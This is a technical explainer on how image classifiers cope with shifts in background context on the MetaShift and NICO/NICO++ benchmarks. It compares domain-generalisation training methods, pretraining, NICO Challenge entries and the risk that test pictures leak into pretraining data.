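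*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that take all their evidence from the model under test. It adds a second source of evidence, a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data. This should help when the two models make different mistakes. If both had learned to associate cats with sofas, their agreement would be misleading.

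Labeling some pictures is still the safer choice for a developer with a particular new context in mind. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 points, without any assumption about features or confidence.

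## Do special training methods or large-scale pretraining help on these datasets?

Developers can prepare a classifier for new contexts with a special training method that makes it rely less on context, or with pretraining, which means starting from a network that has already learned from a much larger collection. On NICO++, the best special method raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over ordinary training, while pretraining on ImageNet raised it by about 24. Special methods did better on MetaShift, but mainly when the training pictures contained very few exceptions to the correlation between class and context.

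Nearly all of these comparisons date from 2019 to 2023 and use networks that are small by 2026 standards. The scores are therefore out of date, but the differences between methods are still informative.

### Four methods that compare contexts

Liang and Zou compared ordinary training with four methods, all of which divide the training pictures into groups, such as contexts:

- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each context. Grass is such a feature if it suggests "dog" in one context and nothing in another.
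- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in the context where the loss is highest, instead of the average loss.
- CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between contexts in the averages of the features and in how the features vary together.
- CDANN (a conditional adversarial method) adds a second network that learns to recognise a picture's context from its features. The main network learns features that make this as hard as possible.

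Such methods can detect that a clue is unreliable only if its link to the class changes between training contexts. In the hardest dog task, the training dogs appear with boats or surfboards, nearly always outdoors, while the cats appear indoors. Comparing the boat images with the surfboard images cannot reveal that an indoor animal could be a dog, so there is little reason to expect any of the four methods to solve this task.

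### A lead of one picture

Liang and Zou conclude that ordinary training performs best when shifts are moderate. It did come first at the smallest distance in all four of their two-class tasks:

| Tested class | Test pictures | Ordinary training | Runner-up | Lead in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 129 | 84.4% | 83.7% (GroupDRO) | 1 |
| Truck | 161 | 95.0% | 94.4% (CDANN) | 1 |
| Horse | 140 | 96.4% | 94.3% (IRM) | 3 |
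| Cup | 375 | 88.8% | 88.3% (IRM) | 2 |

None of these leads is convincing by itself. Suppose the two networks in the horse task gave different answers on only three pictures, and ordinary training was right on all three. If the networks were equally good, all three pictures would favor the same network a quarter of the time by chance. Liang and Zou report one accuracy for each setting and mention no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the ranking would hold with a different random starting point.

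Four first places in a row are better evidence. If the five methods were equally good, ordinary training would win all four tasks about once in 625 times. It also won the ten-class version of the dog task, by 6 points. These are the averages over the four two-class tasks, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Method | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
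| IRM | 87.6% | 80.2% | 58.1% | 53.2% |
| GroupDRO | 87.6% | 77.1% | 61.9% | 49.4% |
| CORAL | 87.6% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 49.7% |
| CDANN | 86.8% | 77.9% | 60.9% | 49.2% |

Ordinary training leads by almost 4 points at the shortest distance but comes last at the two longest. IRM does best at the second and farthest distances, and CORAL at the third. A distance's rank within its task seems to matter more than the value of d. Ordinary training came first on trucks at a distance of 0.81 but last on horses at 0.63, where CORAL recognised 11 more of the 140 horses.

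This pattern may arise partly because the special methods fit the training data less closely. The test pictures in each task show only one class. A network that learns less from its training pictures should score closer to the 50% expected from guessing. It would therefore score lower than ordinary training at small distances and higher wherever ordinary training falls below 50%. That would match the results for dogs and cups, where ordinary training scored between 24% and 40% at the two largest distances. But for trucks and horses, ordinary training stayed above 60% at those distances, and the special methods still scored higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, which this explanation doesn't account for.

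Liang and Zou ran every method with DomainBed's default settings. A method such as IRM can help or hurt depending on the strength of its penalty, so the methods might have done better with other settings.

### Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors

The indoor and outdoor test gives special methods a fairer chance, because its training pictures include some exceptions to the correlation. These are the results on Liang and Zou's 576 test pictures, with exceptions making up 12%, 6% or 1% of the 1,700 training pictures:

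| Method | Average, 12% | Average, 6% | Average, 1% | Worst group, 12% | Worst group, 6% | Worst group, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| IRM | 82.5% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 72.9% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| GroupDRO | 83.7% | 81.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 81.6% | 75.5% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| CDANN | 83.6% | 81.0% | 77.4% | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

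If the four groups are equal in size, each has 144 pictures, and one picture changes worst-group accuracy by 0.69 points. The groups are probably equal, because all fifteen worst-group accuracies correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 144. In its worst group, CDANN then gets five more pictures right than ordinary training does with 12% exceptions, the same number with 6%, and nine more with 1%. Nine pictures are about 6 points, which is less than the 8 points or so that chance can add to or subtract from an accuracy measured on 144 pictures.

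Liang and Zou write that the special methods typically beat ordinary training on the worst group. In this table, they win seven of twelve comparisons, tie one and lose four. The margin is often only two pictures.

The ten-class version and the version built from COCO make the case stronger for the rarest exceptions. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy, compared with ordinary training, when exceptions made up 1% of the training pictures (in the ten-class version, only of the cats and dogs):

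| Method | Two classes | Ten classes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | −3.4 | +10.4 | +0.6 |
| GroupDRO | +1.4 | +18.1 | +4.8 |
| CORAL | +3.5 | +4.7 | +11.3 |
| CDANN | +6.3 | +22.8 | +7.5 |

Eleven of the twelve changes are improvements, and CDANN's gain of 22.8 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test pictures. The three versions are not independent, because they share the same kind of scene and probably some photographs. Even so, the special methods seem to help when exceptions are very rare.

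The advantage disappears with slightly more exceptions. At 6% exceptions (7% in the COCO version), the special methods beat ordinary training in only three of twelve comparisons, and at 12% or 13% they did so in seven.

Adding exceptions also helped more than changing the method. Raising their share from 1% to 6% improved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 14 points in the two-class test, 30 points with ten classes and 25 points on COCO. Each gain was larger than the best special method's gain at 1%. In the two-class test, the change amounts to about 85 photographs, which a developer could collect in an afternoon.

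The gains from special methods may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because DomainBed's version of ordinary training already draws more often from small groups. If that version treated the exceptions as a small group, training without this adjustment would do worse than the reported baseline.

### Batch balancing on NICO

He and colleagues designed a method for developers who have no context labels. They call it CNBB, for a convolutional network with batch balancing. It gives each training picture a weight, chosen so that the network's features no longer occur together more often than chance:

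1. The network turns each picture in a batch into features between −1 and 1. A penalty pushes every feature towards one end or the other, so that it is practically on or off.
2. For each feature in turn, the method compares the pictures where it is on with those where it is off. It chooses weights that make the averages of all the other features as similar as possible in the two sets.
3. The network then trains on the weighted pictures.

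Suppose a network has one feature for a dog's ears and one for snow, and is trained on a batch of eight pictures. Three pictures have both, three have neither, one has only ears, and one has only snow. Snow then occurs in three of the four pictures with ears but in only one of the four without. If the two pictures with only one of the features get a weight of 3/12 each and the other six get 1/12 each, snow has half the weight among pictures with ears and half among those without. Snow no longer predicts ears in the weighted batch, so the network is less likely to confuse the two.

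The exact problem for each batch is

minimise the sum, over all features, of ‖ difference in weighted averages ‖² + α × (sum of squared weights)

The second term stops the method from putting nearly all the weight on a few pictures. A very large α makes the weights equal, so the method becomes ordinary training plus the penalty on the features.

CNBB beat a plain network in all 15 tests in which He and colleagues changed the contexts, always by less than 2 percentage points. The average gain was 1.2 points when only the proportions of contexts changed, 1.2 when some contexts were missing from training, and 1.5 when one context dominated and all test contexts were new. On a random split, CNBB scored 49.9% and the plain network 49.6%, a difference of about seven pictures out of 2,000.

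He and colleagues interpret the averages as a sign that CNBB helps more when the shift is larger, but their individual results only partly agree. In the experiment with new test contexts, the gain fell from 1.9 to 1.3 points as one training context became more dominant, although the Non-I.I.D. Index rose. They also tried nine values of α and plotted test accuracy against α, but did not describe a separate set of images for choosing it. If they chose α by test accuracy, CNBB had several chances to score well and the plain network had only one.

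Later scores on the original NICO are much higher than the 2019 figures. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports 85.2% on animals and 80.1% on vehicles for DecAug, a method that separates features that determine the class from features that only correlate with it. CuMix, which trains on blended images, reached 76.8% and 74.7%. Accuracy on NICO depends heavily on the split and the network, so the increase since 2019 doesn't measure progress in special training methods.

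### Nineteen methods on NICO++

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary training and 19 special methods on NICO++, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They repeated each run three times, in both the standard tests and the flexible ones, where the contexts differ between classes:

| Test | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the test contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 79.2% (EoA) | 89.3% |
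| Flexible, context can suggest the wrong class | 74.2% | 77.4% (StableNet) | 84.6% |
| Flexible, without that misleading link | 78.0% | 79.6% (EoA) | 86.2% |

The standard figures are averages over the six contexts. They differ slightly from the overall accuracies because some contexts have more pictures than others.

In the standard tests, the best method, EoA, closed only about a sixth of the gap between ordinary training and a network trained on the test contexts. But the improvement is real, because EoA was ahead in all six contexts and its 1.9-point lead far exceeds the variation across random starting points (standard deviations of about 0.10 points for ordinary training and 0.04 for EoA). On PACS, the standard deviation for ordinary training was 0.82 points, so a 1.9-point lead would be much weaker evidence of a real improvement there.

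NICO++ also leaves less room for an unfair choice of settings. When Zhang and colleagues chose a trained network by its accuracy on the test pictures instead of from the training contexts alone, the accuracy of ordinary training rose by 2.66 points on PACS and by 0.39 on NICO++. The example on the NICO++ code page tries ten random settings for a method, while Liang and Zou used only the defaults.

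EoA, short for "ensemble of averages", averages a network's weights over many training steps and combines several such networks, without using information about context. SWAD, which also averages weights, came second in the standard tests at 78.9%. Of the methods that Liang and Zou had tested on MetaShift, CORAL scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary training, and GroupDRO and IRM were within 0.2 points of it.

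The largest gain came from StableNet, which closed nearly a third of the gap in the flexible test where contexts can mislead. Some of NICO++'s makers had designed StableNet, and like CNBB, it weights the training pictures to remove correlations between features. Such a method should help most when the training data contain a false link between context and class, and MetaShift's results with 1% exceptions are consistent with this.

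A method's ranking can change from one test to another even if its results vary little between runs with different random starting points. In the standard tests, IRM matched ordinary training, while MixStyle, which mixes the visual styles of pictures, was 6 points worse. In a further test with six training contexts, MixStyle matched ordinary training and IRM was 9 points worse. These changes are far larger than the variation between runs, so the choice of contexts or the settings must have caused them.

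In that further test, using a larger network helped more than any of the special training methods. Ordinary training reached 68.4% with ResNet-18 and 77.6% with ResNet-50, while the best special method on ResNet-18 reached 71.3%.

### The NICO Challenge

The 2022 NICO Challenge tested how well teams could do without pretraining. In the first track, entrants trained on 88,866 NICO++ pictures in 60 classes, with context labels. The organisers tested the entries on other contexts shared across classes, using 13,907 pictures during the competition and 35,920 private ones at the end. The second track included contexts specific to each class and gave entrants no context labels.

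The organisers banned pretrained weights to keep the test contexts unfamiliar. NICO-official (2022), in *NO external data (including ImageNet) can be used*, ruled out all other outside data for the same reason. It did let entrants normalise their pictures with ImageNet's average colour values, which contain no information about the test contexts. *NICO Challenge* states that the ban was also meant to encourage new ideas instead of more training data. The organisers enforced the ban by retraining the models of all top-ten teams.

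The competition allowed entrants to combine several networks if the whole system could train on eight GPUs, but it forbade further training on the test images, according to the reply to vtddggg (2022), *If we can use model ensemble or test-time augmentation?* A team also named vtddggg later won the second track, with 81.2% accuracy on the private images.

The winners of the first track did not use a method designed for context shifts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a series of general improvements, each added to the ones before:

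| Change | Accuracy on the public test pictures |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 56.6% |
| Change the picture size every five passes through the data | 64.3% |
| Blend pictures or paste parts of one into another | 76.5% |
| Apply random alterations, such as rotation | 78.9% |
| Average the answers for several versions of each test picture | 80.5% |
| Also learn four broad classes: plant, animal, vehicle and object | 81.5% |
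| Use larger pictures | 84.1% |
| Train for longer | 86.9% |
| Combine three networks | 88.2% |

In a competition built on unaltered photographs, blending and pasting training pictures raised accuracy by 12 points, the most of any step. A mixed picture that is 60% dog on grass and 40% bus in a street is labeled 60% "dog" and 40% "bus". These pictures look unnatural, but they prevent each background from appearing only with its own class.

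Other entries also mixed pictures. Lu, in *Domain Generalization with Global Sample Mixup*, mixed pictures from different contexts and came third in the first track with 74.1%. Lu's explanation is that mixing produces many new backgrounds. *Decoupled Mixup for Generalized Visual Recognition* (2022) combined its own mixing method with layered random alterations and larger pictures.

By contrast, three methods designed to handle shifts lowered the winning system's accuracy: CORAL by 1.0 point, StableNet by 1.2 and SWAD by 2.4. Accuracy also fell when Chen and colleagues trained the network to name each picture's context as a second task. They suspect that this drew the network towards the surroundings and away from the object.

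Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022), who came second in both tracks, reached a similar conclusion in *SimpleDG*. They trained on dim, grass, rock and water pictures and tested on autumn and outdoor ones. Ordinary training with strong alterations scored 70.1%. Seven special methods with the same alterations all scored lower, between 68.3% and 69.5%, though the smallest difference could be due to chance.

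They gained almost 2 points by averaging the answers of several networks. Averaging networks of the same design helped only if the networks had trained with different alterations or random seeds, because averaging can't correct errors that the networks share.

These results don't prove that the winning changes reduce dependence on context, because Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy on new pictures from the training contexts. A network with little training data may get better at recognising everything, and the gap between familiar and new contexts could remain as wide as before.

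The public scores also overestimated performance on the final test. The winning entry fell from 88.2% on the public pictures to 75.7% on the private ones, and other leading teams lost 12 to 14 points. The private pictures were probably harder, since these teams all lost about the same amount, though they may have tuned their systems to the public pictures.

### What pretraining adds

Zhang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with and without pretrained ImageNet weights. In one test, the training contexts were grass, water, rock, autumn, indoor and dim, and the test contexts were sand, winter, outdoor and dark. Ordinary training reached 77.6% accuracy with the pretrained weights and 54.0% without them. In a second test, with other contexts held out, it reached 79.1% and 55.0%.

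No special training method came close to making up the difference. In the first test, the best network trained from scratch used StableNet and scored 56.3%. The special methods raised scores by at most about 2 points, whether or not the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

The 24-point gain from pretraining depends on how well the network trains without it. The winners of the NICO Challenge started from 56.6%, close to the result of Zhang and colleagues, and reached 86.9% with a single network and no outside pictures. The two improvements aren't strictly comparable because the test pictures differed, but long training on varied pictures can clearly replace part of what ImageNet provides.

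The transformer, a newer type of network, depended on pretraining even more. Lv and colleagues trained one from scratch on NICO++, and it fitted its training pictures well but got only 30% accuracy in new contexts. A pretrained version reached 87%. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text from the web, reached 90% after further training on NICO++.

Part of the gain must come from better vision in general, since a pretrained network can already recognise edges, fur and wheels. Another part may come from pretraining on pictures that include the test contexts. Zhang and colleagues object to ImageNet pretraining for this reason. ImageNet pictures show many backgrounds, so a network pretrained on them may already recognise dogs on sand even if sand is missing from the NICO++ training pictures.

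A further experiment could separate these two explanations. Zhang and colleagues report how well a pretrained network does when it also trains on the test contexts, but not how well a network trained from scratch does in the same setting. If pretraining still added 24 points when both networks trained on those contexts, general visual ability would explain most of the benefit. A much smaller gain would suggest that knowledge of the contexts matters.

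Whether to allow pretraining depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a method can generalise from a few contexts, researchers should keep the other contexts out of every stage of training. A developer checking whether a classifier will work on users' photographs has no reason to avoid pretrained weights, because the finished product would use them.

### Have large models already seen the test pictures?

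Web training data may contain the test pictures themselves, as well as pictures with similar contexts. The photographs in MetaShift are also in YFCC100M and COCO, two public collections that developers often use for training. The pictures in NICO and NICO++ came from search engines, so they were already on the open web.

NICO's pictures may be especially vulnerable to leakage from pretraining data. A search for "dog on snow" finds pictures partly through the words around them, and models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with such words. If a NICO picture is in the training data, the text paired with it may well name both the class and the context.

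The concern extends beyond exact copies. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual way of testing domain generalisation may still leak information about the test data.

The possible effect of copies on a score is easy to work out. If a share c of the test pictures were in the training data, and the model is right on all of those, then

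measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × accuracy on new pictures

CLIP scored 3 points more than the other pretrained transformer in Lv and colleagues' test. If this difference came entirely from CLIP having seen copies of test pictures in pretraining, it would have to have seen about 23% of them, assuming that the other transformer had seen none and that both were equally good on new pictures. That is possible, but raising a model's score from 77% to 90% in this way would require copies of about 57% of the test pictures.

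Copies also make a model seem less dependent on context than it is. If 23% of the pictures in every context were copies, a real difference of 20 points between two contexts would appear as about 15. A large loss of accuracy in unusual contexts is therefore believable even if the model may have seen the pictures, while a small loss is weaker evidence that it has stopped relying on context.

If the training data are public, a researcher can search them for near-copies of the test pictures and report accuracy with those test pictures excluded. For a closed model, the simplest safeguard is to test on unpublished photographs. A few hundred new pictures of cats and dogs, half taken indoors and half outdoors, would be enough to detect a 15-point gap in accuracy.

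### Newer models and current uses

The 90% for CLIP dates from 2022 and is of little use for judging the multimodal models of 2026. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, a small Qwen3.5 model lost about half as much accuracy as the older GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that newer models depend less on context but still use it. Those losses are not comparable with accuracies on MetaShift or NICO++, because the photographs and the task were different.

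In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used the datasets for purposes other than comparing training methods. For example, *$A^2$* studies how models locate animals, and Yu, Zou and colleagues worked on generating pictures that are likely to cause errors.

Developers can also use MetaShift's many subsets to find a classifier's weak points, by running a finished model on every subset of a class and looking for contexts where it often fails. This requires no training, so photographs shared between training and test subsets are not a problem unless the model's pretraining data included them.

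Such a search will also turn up false alarms. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% on each of 1,000 subsets of 25 photographs. By chance, it would score 80% or less on about seven of them. The developer might find plausible explanations for these seven apparent weaknesses, even though none of them is real.

To avoid this, the developer can look for weak subsets in half of the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half. No photograph should appear in both halves, even as a different entry, because one photograph can belong to dozens of subsets. Checking the errors by hand would then show whether the model or the label was wrong.
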